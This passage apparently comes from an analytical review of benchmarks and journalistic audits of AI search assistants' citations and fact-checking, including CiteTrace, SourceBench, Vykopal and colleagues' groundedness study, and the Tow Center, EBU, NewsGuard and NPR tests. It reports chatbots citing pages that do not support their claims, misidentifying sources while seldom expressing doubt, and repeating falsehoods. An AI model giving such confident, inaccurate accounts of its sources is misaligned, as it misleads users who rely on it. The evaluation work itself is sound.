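GPT-5 cited official sources but often made claims that the judge couldn't find in them. Claude Haiku reproduced its sources accurately, but almost a third of them came from blogs and social media. In one case, it explained the risks of exercising after giving blood in words nearly identical to those on a fitness app's blog.

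That case also points to a likely flaw in the comparison. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues scored the last two sentences of the answer before each link. For Claude, they list the extracted unit as "cited_text", a field that in Anthropic's search tool holds a short excerpt from the cited page, not the sentence Claude wrote. If they scored the excerpt, the judge was comparing each page with a quotation from it, and Claude's low failure rate would be weak evidence that its answers match their sources. The trade-off remains without Claude, since among the other eight models, those with fewer fidelity failures still tended to cite more unsuitable sources.

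GPT-5's rate may be too high for a different reason. A user asked in what sense 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this the lowest fidelity score because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. Fact-checkers often do such calculations, so a benchmark for them has to accept a figure that a reader can calculate from the source.

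### How much depends on the provider

Models from the same provider had similar profiles. Seo and colleagues calculate that the provider accounts for 96% of the variance between the ten models in suitability and 88% in fidelity, and they suggest that the search system matters more than the model. Judging by the overall spread of the scores, the provider accounts for about 4% of all the variation in suitability and 7% in fidelity. Most of the variation is between citations from the same model, so individual citations still need checking even with a good provider.

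Perplexity's two models provide the clearest evidence on the role of the search system. Sonar Reasoning Pro had barely half the fidelity failures of Sonar, but its sources were no more suitable. This suggests that reasoning changes how a model uses pages more than which pages it gets. For xAI's two models, reasoning made almost no difference to fidelity or source suitability. Seo and colleagues couldn't swap one company's search system for another's, and the companies also differ in many other ways, including how they train their models to cite.

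The suitability failure rate was 38.3% for medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other subjects. Part of that gap comes from the matrix, because its lowest scores are concentrated in the rows for those three subjects.

More than a third of the citations led to pages that Seo and colleagues couldn't download, which affects these results too. The failure rate was highest for forums and blogs, which often block automated visitors, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher than the measured one. But they also had trouble with PDF files, which are common among research papers and official reports, and losing those would make the measured share too high.

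### Scoring the cited page itself

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines each cited page in more detail and ignores what the answer says about it. Its evaluator scores each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the reputation of the website, and a readable layout. The content scores count one and a half times as much as the others, and the total is scaled to 100.

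Jin and colleagues collected 3,996 pages by putting 100 questions to eight language models, three AI search tools and Google Search. Twenty of the questions are fact-checks, and the table gives the total for those 20 and for all 100.

| System | Fact-checking questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 85.9 | 81.8 |
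| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Exa | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Google Search, top five results | 83.5 | 79.9 |
| Tavily | 82.3 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 ranked first here, as it did for suitability in CiteTrace. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it fairly likely that GPT-5 chose more authoritative pages. On the fact-checking questions, the top five results of an ordinary Google search scored higher than the pages cited by any Gemini model or by Perplexity. With only 20 questions, though, the smaller gaps mean little.

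Averaging eight qualities also obscures factual accuracy, which matters most in a fact-check. A page with the lowest accuracy score and full marks for everything else would get 87.4, more than the overall average of every system except GPT-5. A benchmark for fact-checking would do better to require a minimum accuracy score than to let other qualities, such as layout, make up for false claims.

The evaluator is a language model that Jin and colleagues tuned on 45 pages graded by two graduate students. Its average error on those pages was 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. Its examples came from the same 45 pages, so its error on unfamiliar pages could be larger. The evaluator is least accurate on freshness, the score that should separate an early report of Pogba's departure from the later denial.

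Jin and colleagues also connected the same model to different search tools, which Seo and colleagues couldn't do. DeepSeek's standard model scored 70.1 for its sources with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee, while its reasoning model scored higher with Tavily (75.8) than with Gensee (74.1). The search tool matters, but which one is better depends on the model. One author is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee.

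### A newer model and facts that have changed

The models in these audits date from before summer 2026. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested several open models and a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models. They collected 225 facts that changed after mid-February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and companies' chief executives. Some of the prompts ask whether a statement is accurate, so of the live-web studies, this one is closest to fact-checking.

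In one test, Walters and colleagues asked Luna in August whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them, and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

Luna did well overall, with 93.5% accuracy on simple questions, even though in 53.6% of its searches it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. Only 2.6% of its answers had a citation that contradicted them. This rate is far lower than the failure rates in the other audits mainly because it counts only contradictions, which were also rare in CiteTrace, and leaves out pages that merely fail to mention the fact.

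To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and the open models the same saved search results. Answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Contradictory citations fell from 6.4% to 2.3%. For sport, the open models' answers from extracts were out of date 20.2% of the time.

Models may skip opening pages for particular kinds of question, so these comparisons don't prove that reading the page prevents the error. An experiment that put the page directly in the prompt gives stronger evidence. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page in the search results, and none when the page was in its prompt. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, down from 16.

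Most prompts required the model to finish with a fixed verdict such as "accurate" or "cannot verify". In a separate check, this requirement lowered the rate at which Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Someone who asks the same thing in ordinary conversation, without asking for a fixed verdict, may therefore get a worse fact-check than the researchers scored.

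## A method that scores groundedness by the credibility of the source

CiteTrace scores citations one at a time, so it doesn't show how many of an answer's statements have at least one good source behind them. Vykopal and colleagues count these statements in a study they posted in October 2025 and presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. All their questions are about claims that fact-checkers have examined.

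### One hundred claims, asked six ways

They took 100 claims from fact-checking organisations' articles, 20 on each of five topics: health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war, and "local" matters in countries including Malta and Kenya. One claim was that Switzerland pays 200 francs to anyone who reports a neighbour for heating a home above 19°C. The war claims all came from Russian disinformation campaigns.

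Each assistant received each claim in six versions, three meant to sound like a fact-checker and three like someone who already believes the claim.

| Role | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Fact-checker | "Fact-check the following claim: …" |
| Fact-checker | "Is it true that …?" |
| Fact-checker | "Given that …, can you explain this by providing evidence?" |
| Believer | "From what I have seen, it is likely that …", then a request for details |
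| Believer | "Certain discoveries have shown that …", then a request for support |
| Believer | The claim rewritten as a question |

The third fact-checker prompt is worded as if the claim were true, as a believer would word it. It arguably implies more belief in the claim than the first believer prompt, which presents the claim only as likely. The two roles therefore differ less than their names suggest, so comparing them will tend to understate the effect of framing.

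Some of the claims are true. Kamala Harris did co-sponsor the Green New Deal resolution in 2019. Another claim says that the United States labelled antifa a terrorist organisation under Donald Trump, and Trump signed an order doing so in September 2025, around the time of the study. A user who "believes" a true claim is well served by good sources for it.

Vykopal and colleagues ran 600 chats per assistant, using six prompts for each of 100 claims. They automated a web browser to type the prompts into the public websites of ChatGPT (first with GPT-4o, then with GPT-5), Perplexity, and Qwen Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They avoided developer interfaces because a public website may filter sources differently. They kept web search on throughout, so the results don't show how often an assistant would have answered from memory. Qwen Chat refused to answer 20 times.

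### Rating the sources

The ratings come from Media Bias Fact Check, which covered about 8,000 websites. Vykopal and colleagues categorized other sites themselves, counting government sites and research publications as credible, social media as mixed, and known disinformation sites as low in credibility. Each rating has a score.

| Rating | Score |
|---|---|
| High or very high | 1 |
| Mostly factual | 0.5 |
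| Mixed, or not rated | 0 |
| Low | −0.5 |
| Very low, or satire | −1 |

The *credibility rate* is the share of an answer's sources with a score above zero, and the *non-credibility rate* is the share with a score below zero. Only the sign matters, so a site rated "mostly factual" counts as much as one rated "very high".

Many weak sources score zero, so citing them doesn't raise the non-credibility rate. Mehr has a "mixed" rating, so citing it for the Pogba rumour would not raise the rate unless the researchers had separately listed Mehr as a disinformation site. Posts on Facebook and Reddit don't raise it either. Qwen Chat cited Facebook more than any other site, with 141 links, or 3.1% of its total, although Vykopal and colleagues report that all social media made up only 1.8% of Qwen Chat's citations.

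They write in the main text that they excluded unrated sites, but in the appendix that they gave them a score of zero, which would leave them in the denominator. If they did score them zero, every small newspaper without a rating would lower the credibility rate just as a bad source would. GPT-5 has a credibility rate of 71.4% and a non-credibility rate of 2.0%, so more than a quarter of the sources it cited counted as neither. Popular Science was still quoting the 71.4% figure in 2026, with the sensible caution that it doesn't mean three in ten answers were wrong.

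### From an answer to three scores

The steps follow VERIFY, the pipeline from FactBench, except that the judge receives only the pages that the answer cites. One language model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the text.

1. It splits the answer into atomic units and labels each one. Only units labelled "fact" or "claim" go further.
2. It rewrites each of these units so that it makes sense alone.
3. Software cuts the cited pages into chunks of 500 characters and picks the five closest in meaning to the unit.
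4. The model reads the five chunks and decides whether they support the unit, contradict it, or leave it unverifiable.
5. It also judges separately whether credible sources support the unit and whether non-credible sources do.

Vykopal and colleagues remove units labeled "reported claim" from the score at the first step. If an answer mentions "claims circulating online" that Pogba was quitting the team, the judge can't use his denial to mark that unit as contradicted.

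That solves one problem but creates another. Much of a good fact-check consists of attributed statements, such as what a ministry announced or what a study found, and a model can get those wrong. If it wrote that Reuters had confirmed Pogba's departure, the labelling step might well exclude the sentence, and nobody would check it against Reuters. A better rule would keep the unit and test whether the named source said it. Vykopal and colleagues don't report how many units the label removed, but the share of all units left out of scoring, including questions and opinions, ranged from 11% for Perplexity to 24% for Qwen Chat.

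Dividing by V, the number of units that remain, gives the three scores:

Groundedness = S ÷ V

Credible groundedness = C ÷ V

Non-credible groundedness = N ÷ V

S is the number of units that at least one cited source supports, C is the number that a credible source supports, and N is the number that a non-credible source supports. For example, suppose an answer about Pogba makes ten factual statements and cites Reuters, his club's website (unrated) and a gossip site rated "low".

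| Statements | Which pages support them? | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reuters | S and C |
| 1 | Reuters and the gossip site | S, C and N |
| 1 | The gossip site | S and N |
| 2 | The club's website | S |
| 1 | None, and no page mentions the matter | – |
| 1 | None, and Reuters contradicts it | – |

Eight of the ten statements have support, so groundedness is 80%. Credible groundedness is 50% and non-credible groundedness is 20%. These two don't add up to 80% because one statement counts in both and the two that rely on the club count in neither. The contradicted statement and the one missing from the sources lower the score equally, though a reader would probably mind the contradicted one much more.

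### What the four assistants cited

| | Perplexity | Qwen Chat | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility rate (%) | 86.3 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 71.4 |
| Non-credibility rate (%) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Groundedness (%) | 86.0 | 74.1 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| Credible groundedness (%) | 81.1 | 71.6 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| Non-credible groundedness (%) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Chats citing disinformation (%) | 3.5 | 4 | 14 | 15 |
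| Sources per chat | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Share of citations to fact-checkers (%) | 35.3 | 15.8 | 27.0 | 23.6 |

Perplexity did best on all five credibility and groundedness scores and cited disinformation least often. Qwen Chat's results show most clearly why both properties should be measured. It came second for source credibility but last for groundedness, because about a quarter of its statements had no support in the pages it cited. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with groundedness only 1.5 points below Perplexity's but credible groundedness 5.6 points below.

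The disinformation figures depend partly on how many sources an assistant cites. GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources per chat as Perplexity, which gave it more chances to include a disinformation site. Across all four assistants, such sites made up 337 of 28,698 sources, or 1.2%. This low overall share is compatible with one in seven GPT-5 chats citing at least one of them.

GPT-5's last place for credibility is odd, because it ranked first for source quality in both CiteTrace and SourceBench. Those studies rate sources differently, and they may also have tested a different version of GPT-5. They probably used the version OpenAI offers to developers, which reasons before answering by default. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 answered nine out of ten of these prompts without its "thinking" mode.

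Citations of fact-checking sites also raise the credibility rates considerably. At least 80% of chats with Perplexity and both ChatGPT models cited such a site, as did 63% of those with Qwen Chat. Vykopal and colleagues had reworded the claims so that a search wouldn't lead straight back to the articles they came from. This worked fairly well, since each assistant retrieved only two to five of the original articles, but other organisations had often checked the same claims. If all fact-checkers count as credible, removing them would leave Perplexity with a credibility rate of very roughly 79% and Qwen Chat with 76%, eliminating most of the gap between them. For a claim that nobody has yet checked, all four assistants would probably cite less credible sources.

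### The war and local claims

The assistants had different problems with these two topics. The table gives percentages.

| Assistant | War: non-credibility rate | War: non-credible groundedness | Local: groundedness | Local: credible groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 0.3 | 81.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen Chat | 1.9 | 0.2 | 69.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 3.2 | 74.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 82.7 | 63.9 |

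The war accounted for 129 of the 337 disinformation sources. About three-quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets, including News Pravda, which belongs to a network accused of flooding the web with material for AI systems to find. Climate change came next with 88, and it was GPT-5's worst topic, with a non-credibility rate of 3.4%.

Linking to a non-credible site is not always a mistake. GPT-5 and Qwen Chat cited the Russian foreign ministry's site more than any other non-credible site, but it is the best source for what the ministry has said. If an answer quotes the ministry's allegation in order to rebut it, the link is appropriate but still raises the non-credibility rate. Non-credible groundedness is a fairer measure of whether an assistant relied on such a site, because the reported-claim label should keep the quotation out of the count. By that measure, only GPT-4o relied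 much on non-credible sites when answering about the war.

On local claims, groundedness exceeded credible groundedness by between 9 and 19 points. The statements behind this gap must have relied mainly on sites that were unrated or rated "mixed", rather than on disinformation, since Perplexity's non-credible groundedness on the topic was zero. Vykopal and colleagues plausibly suggest that credible information on local matters is harder to find, but it is also harder to recognise, because Media Bias Fact Check concentrates on Western outlets. Its coverage is thin even for ordinary searches. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) could match its ratings to only 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews. A Kenyan newspaper without an entry adds nothing to credible groundedness, even if its reporting is good.

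Vykopal and colleagues also describe Qwen Chat as fragile. When one of its answers included a non-credible source, about 60% of the factual units relied on such sources. But its average non-credible groundedness was only 1.0%, which is consistent with about ten of the 600 chats failing this way. Nearly all of them concerned local claims. Ten chats are too few to establish how bad such failures usually are.

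### Believers and fact-checkers

The believer prompts made little difference. GPT-4o's non-credibility rate rose from 1.8% with the fact-checker prompts to 2.7% with the believer prompts, and GPT-5's rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. Perplexity's fell slightly. The largest change in credible groundedness was a drop of 2.5 points, for Qwen Chat. The confidence intervals for the two roles overlap in every case.

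Vykopal and colleagues nevertheless call the effect on source credibility statistically significant. Their figures for it are identical to those in the same table for differences between assistants, so somebody evidently copied them by mistake. The groundedness row has the same fault, so neither row is usable as evidence. If the groundedness row were correct, framing would have changed credible groundedness by 8.7 points, more than three times the largest change for any assistant.

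The remaining figures suggest a small effect at most, but they don't rule out a larger one. One of the fact-checker prompts presupposes the claim, which makes the comparison less clear. More importantly, the scores measure only the sources and the support they provide, so they wouldn't change if a believer's prompt led an assistant to agree with a false claim while citing the same respectable pages.

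### GPT-5's thinking mode

GPT-5 switched to its thinking mode in 58 of its 600 chats. Its credibility rate was higher in those chats than in the rest (85.8% vs. 69.8%), and its non-credibility rate was lower (0.4% vs. 2.2%). Vykopal and colleagues conclude that thinking makes the answers more reliable.

ChatGPT turned thinking on automatically in some chats, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Topic doesn't seem to explain the higher credibility rate with thinking, because the rate was higher on all five topics. The published averages imply that the thinking chats comprised 14 on health, three on climate change, 11 on US politics, ten on local matters and 20 on the war. The particular claims and wordings could still explain the difference, for example if ChatGPT used thinking mostly for claims with plenty of good coverage. Sending the same prompts with thinking switched on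 and off at random would show whether thinking itself raises the rate.

In CiteTrace, reasoning barely changed the suitability of the sources that Perplexity's and xAI's models cited. If the effect is real, it may be specific to how OpenAI's model searches.

### Where the method falls short

The most serious omission is that Vykopal and colleagues never score whether the assistant told the user that a claim was true or false. An answer could list eight accurate facts about the Swiss energy shortage, each with a link to a reputable newspaper, and then conclude that the 200-franc reward exists. If the pages didn't support that conclusion, it would count as one unsupported statement among nine, and credible groundedness would be 89%.

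A small test in *Althea* (2026), which gave several tools ten fact-checked claims, suggests that the omission matters. ChatGPT with GPT-5 gave the right verdict on all ten, while Perplexity's default model missed two, even though Perplexity ranked higher for source credibility. With only ten claims, the difference could easily be chance, but the test does at least show that a tool can lead in credibility without leading in accuracy.

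A second weakness is that statements without a link face an easier test. Vykopal and colleagues checked a passage with a citation against the source cited there (per-citation support), but they checked a passage without one against every source in the answer (pooled support). An assistant could therefore raise its groundedness by deleting a wrong link, even though the reader would then have less to check the statement against.

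The choice of rule can make a large difference. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that the citations immediately after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the assistant and the setting. Other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial further share of claims. Vykopal and colleagues used different prompts and judges, so these figures can't be used to correct their scores, but they suggest that strict per-citation scoring would lower those scores considerably.

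GPT-4o's website highlighted the exact words that belonged to each link, while for the other assistants Vykopal and colleagues inferred those words from the link's position in the page's code. Some of the differences in groundedness between assistants may therefore also come from how their websites display citations.

Some of the published scores are also inconsistent with the formulas. On health claims, Qwen Chat's credible groundedness is 80.8% and its overall groundedness is 77.3%. Statements supported by credible sources are a subset of those supported by any source, so credible groundedness can't exceed overall groundedness if both percentages have the same denominator. Qwen Chat's credible groundedness is also higher than its overall groundedness on US politics and on the war, by about one percentage point each.

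Vykopal and colleagues don't comment on this. They may have averaged credible groundedness only over chats that cited a credible source, which would leave out some of the worst answers. The software may also have picked five new chunks from the credible pages alone, which could include a supporting passage that missed the top five when chunks were picked from all the pages. Either way, subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the exact share of statements that depend on weaker sources. The gaps on local claims are several times larger than these anomalies and are probably real, but the smaller gaps deserve little weight.

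The short chunks also cause errors. Five chunks contain at most 2,500 characters, less than a typical news article, so a statement that draws on several parts of a long page may look unsupported. The researchers considered human annotation infeasible at this scale, so they didn't measure how often Llama's judgements were right. They chose Llama because VERIFY's evaluation had found that an earlier version's judgements agreed well with people's.

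Finally, each topic has only 20 claims. Six prompts about the same claim tend to bring up many of the same pages, so 120 chats on a topic contain much less information than 120 separate claims would. Differences of a few points between topics could simply reflect which claims the researchers picked.

These problems don't make the basic idea unworkable. Splitting support by source credibility showed that GPT-5 and Perplexity were almost equally grounded, but in different kinds of pages. The same pipeline could add a verdict, use one rule for attributing statements to sources, and report unrated sources as a separate share.

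### Newer models

The companies have since replaced the models tested in this study, so its rankings are not a guide to which assistant to use now. The code and data are public, and several studies have adopted parts of the procedure, but no one seems to have repeated all of it on 2026 models.

The closest work is *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which uses Media Bias Fact Check's ratings to assess the sources of newer models. Its questions come from real conversations with chatbots, and either have a simple factual answer or call for analysis. On the factual questions, the share of highly credible sources was 77.0% for GPT-5.4, 67.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the analytical questions, the three models were closer together, between 70% and 76%.

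GPT-5.4's figure is not evidence of an improvement on GPT-5's 71.4%, because Ceron and colleagues used a different method. They ran the models through APIs, removed blogs, social media, and company and charity sites from the sources each model retrieved, and rated the rest, including those the model did not cite. They did not check whether the pages supported the answers, so their results include no measure comparable to credible groundedness.

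They did measure the accuracy of answers to factual questions, using an automated fact-checker. Gemini retrieved the smallest share of highly credible sources but had the highest accuracy with search, 0.916, against 0.896 for GPT-5.4 and 0.852 for Claude. The gaps are modest and the checker makes mistakes, but this is the second comparison in which the assistant with the best-rated sources was not the most accurate.

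*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests the judges rather than the assistants. Each of its 1,160 examples consists of a question, an answer with citations, and all the documents the search returned, each with a publication time and an authority level. A judge must work through six layers of checks and identify where the answer fails, if it does. Because the judge receives the uncited documents as well as the cited ones, it could in principle detect that an assistant had passed over a better source, which Vykopal and colleagues' method can't do. Like their method, the benchmark measures grounding and not whether the answer is correct.

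NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examines the kind of claim that gave GPT-4o the most trouble. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, and put them to current chatbots and search engines. NPR then reviewed the answers and citations against NewsGuard's fact-checks. The chatbots did better than NPR had expected.

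## Human audits of chatbots in public use

Journalists like those at NPR can't grade hundreds of thousands of citations as a language model can, but they notice things an automated pipeline would probably miss, such as a comedy programme cited as news. Most of these audits also use the same public websites and apps as ordinary users.

In an early audit in 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people found fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Those products have since closed or changed completely, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

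### Finding where a quotation came from

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave eight tools an excerpt from each article and asked them to name its headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

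The researchers counted an answer as correct if it gave the right article, publisher and URL. They used separate labels for incomplete, partly wrong and completely wrong answers, and for cases where the tool gave no information. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered more than 60% incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

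The tools seldom indicated that they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

The 60% figure doesn't show that most citations in ordinary answers are wrong, because few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool that couldn't reach an article should have reported that, but it had little chance of answering correctly. The researchers also ran each query only once. Still, tracing a report to its origin is a basic part of fact-checking, as it was when Alt News checked the Pogba story.

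### Twenty-two broadcasters and thirty questions

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, asked more ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The questions came from the broadcasters' audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?"

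Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and context. For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". At least one significant issue was found in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue (%) | Significant sourcing issue (%) |
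|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing failures. Without it, the rate would be about 18%. An answer could fail because a cited page didn't support it, it had no sources, or it made a claim about its sources that nobody could verify. The 72% therefore covers several faults and is measured per response, so it isn't comparable with the per-citation rates in CiteTrace.

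The wording of the questions may have caused some of the failures. Each question began with an instruction naming the broadcaster, such as "Use DW sources where possible". When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from a satirical Radio France segment as if it were reporting. It also altered the quotation and linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information. Without the instruction, Gemini might not have looked for a Radio France source, though the instruction doesn't excuse the false link.

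Sourcing aside, the assistants had the most trouble with stories that were still changing. Journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the earthquake's death toll but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of chatbot answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in the second. The EBU doesn't seem to have published another international round in 2026.

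### Questions about known falsehoods

NewsGuard's regular audit starts instead from claims its analysts have already found to be false. It tests ten chatbots on these claims with several kinds of prompt, including some that imitate a user trying to spread them. NewsGuard (2025) reported in September 2025 that the chatbots repeated falsehoods in 35% of answers, about twice the rate of a year earlier. They also answered every prompt, after often declining to answer in the previous year's audit.

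TIME reported that NewsGuard links the rise to web search because chatbots gained the ability to search over the same year. The companies also changed their models during that year, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose sources badly.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives without using the malicious prompts. They asked two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

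NPR asked three things about each answer:

1. Does it open with a direct and accurate reply, or challenge the false premise straight away?
2. Does it analyse the premise or its sources accurately at any point?
3. Does it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

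A muddled answer from Meta AI shows why human grading helps. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Vykopal and colleagues' pipeline would probably have labelled the sentence about *Le Point* a "reported claim" and left it unscored.

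NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and compared those failures with the chatbots' complete failures. This standard favors the search engines, since a reader might open only links that repeat the falsehood, yet the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links beneath them.

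Google's AI Overview debunked most of the falsehoods, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on at most 14 answers. NPR graded the gist of each answer and didn't check every sentence against its citation. On citation accuracy, it cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, mostly because the claims had no citation.

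### Before and after a fact-check appears

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims for which no fact-check existed yet. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were investigating, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

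Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. A single entry can cover several models, so 39 isn't a count of wrong answers. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or video. For example, several models accepted a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Such errors are serious, but they are better evidence of how well the models identify images than of how they use written sources.

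OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, and that its prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that some of the models were out of date and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact had presumably published its articles on the claims by then, so Gemini could have found the answers there, and the retest doesn't show what a user would have seen on the first day.

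The second round of questions gives some idea of how much the articles helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair image or a miscaptioned Green Party video corrected itself, and other corrected answers cited Full Fact. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't mayor of New York.

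Full Fact has also begun a benchmark, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in which its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions range from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID, and the staff grade answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. Common faults were giving outdated information and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Daily testing also reveals when answers change from one day to the next, which the Tow Center could not detect with a single run.

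### Why these rates don't describe ordinary use

NewsGuard and NPR chose questions they expected to be difficult. This *adversarial selection* is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate applies only to questions of that kind. Suppose 1% of the claims people check are recent state propaganda, and a chatbot gets 25% of those wrong and 3% of all others. Its overall error rate would be 3.2%, but an audit that used only the propaganda claims would find an error rate of 25%.

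Google made a similar objection to NPR's experiment, calling the questions "rare" and unrepresentative. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as Gemini's general error rate. The objection matters less to someone who has just seen the false story about the monastery and wants to check it, because the relevant error rate for them is the one on propaganda. Adversarial selection also does little to distort comparisons between tools that receive the same questions, such as NPR's comparison of chatbots and search engines.

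The EBU's questions are closer to ordinary use because they came from audiences, but the broadcasters picked 30 of them and added the instruction about sources. None of these audits used a random sample of what people ask.

The definition of failure can matter as much as the choice of questions. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Their answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but only about 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore involved only bias or sourcing, on which judgements differ more. The grading was also mostly automated. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that language models applied standards calibrated to experts' judgements and agreed with the experts 86% of the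 time.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, separately assessed accuracy, debunking and the types of source cited. Readers can therefore tell a chatbot that gives wrong voting rules from one that gives the right rules but cites a weak source. The report also compared answers in English and Spanish.

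### Sites that imitate local newspapers

NewsGuard reported in September 2026 that 81 of 168 chatbot answers (48.2%) in its election audit cited partisan sites made to look like local news. The chatbot told the user what the site was in only one of those answers.

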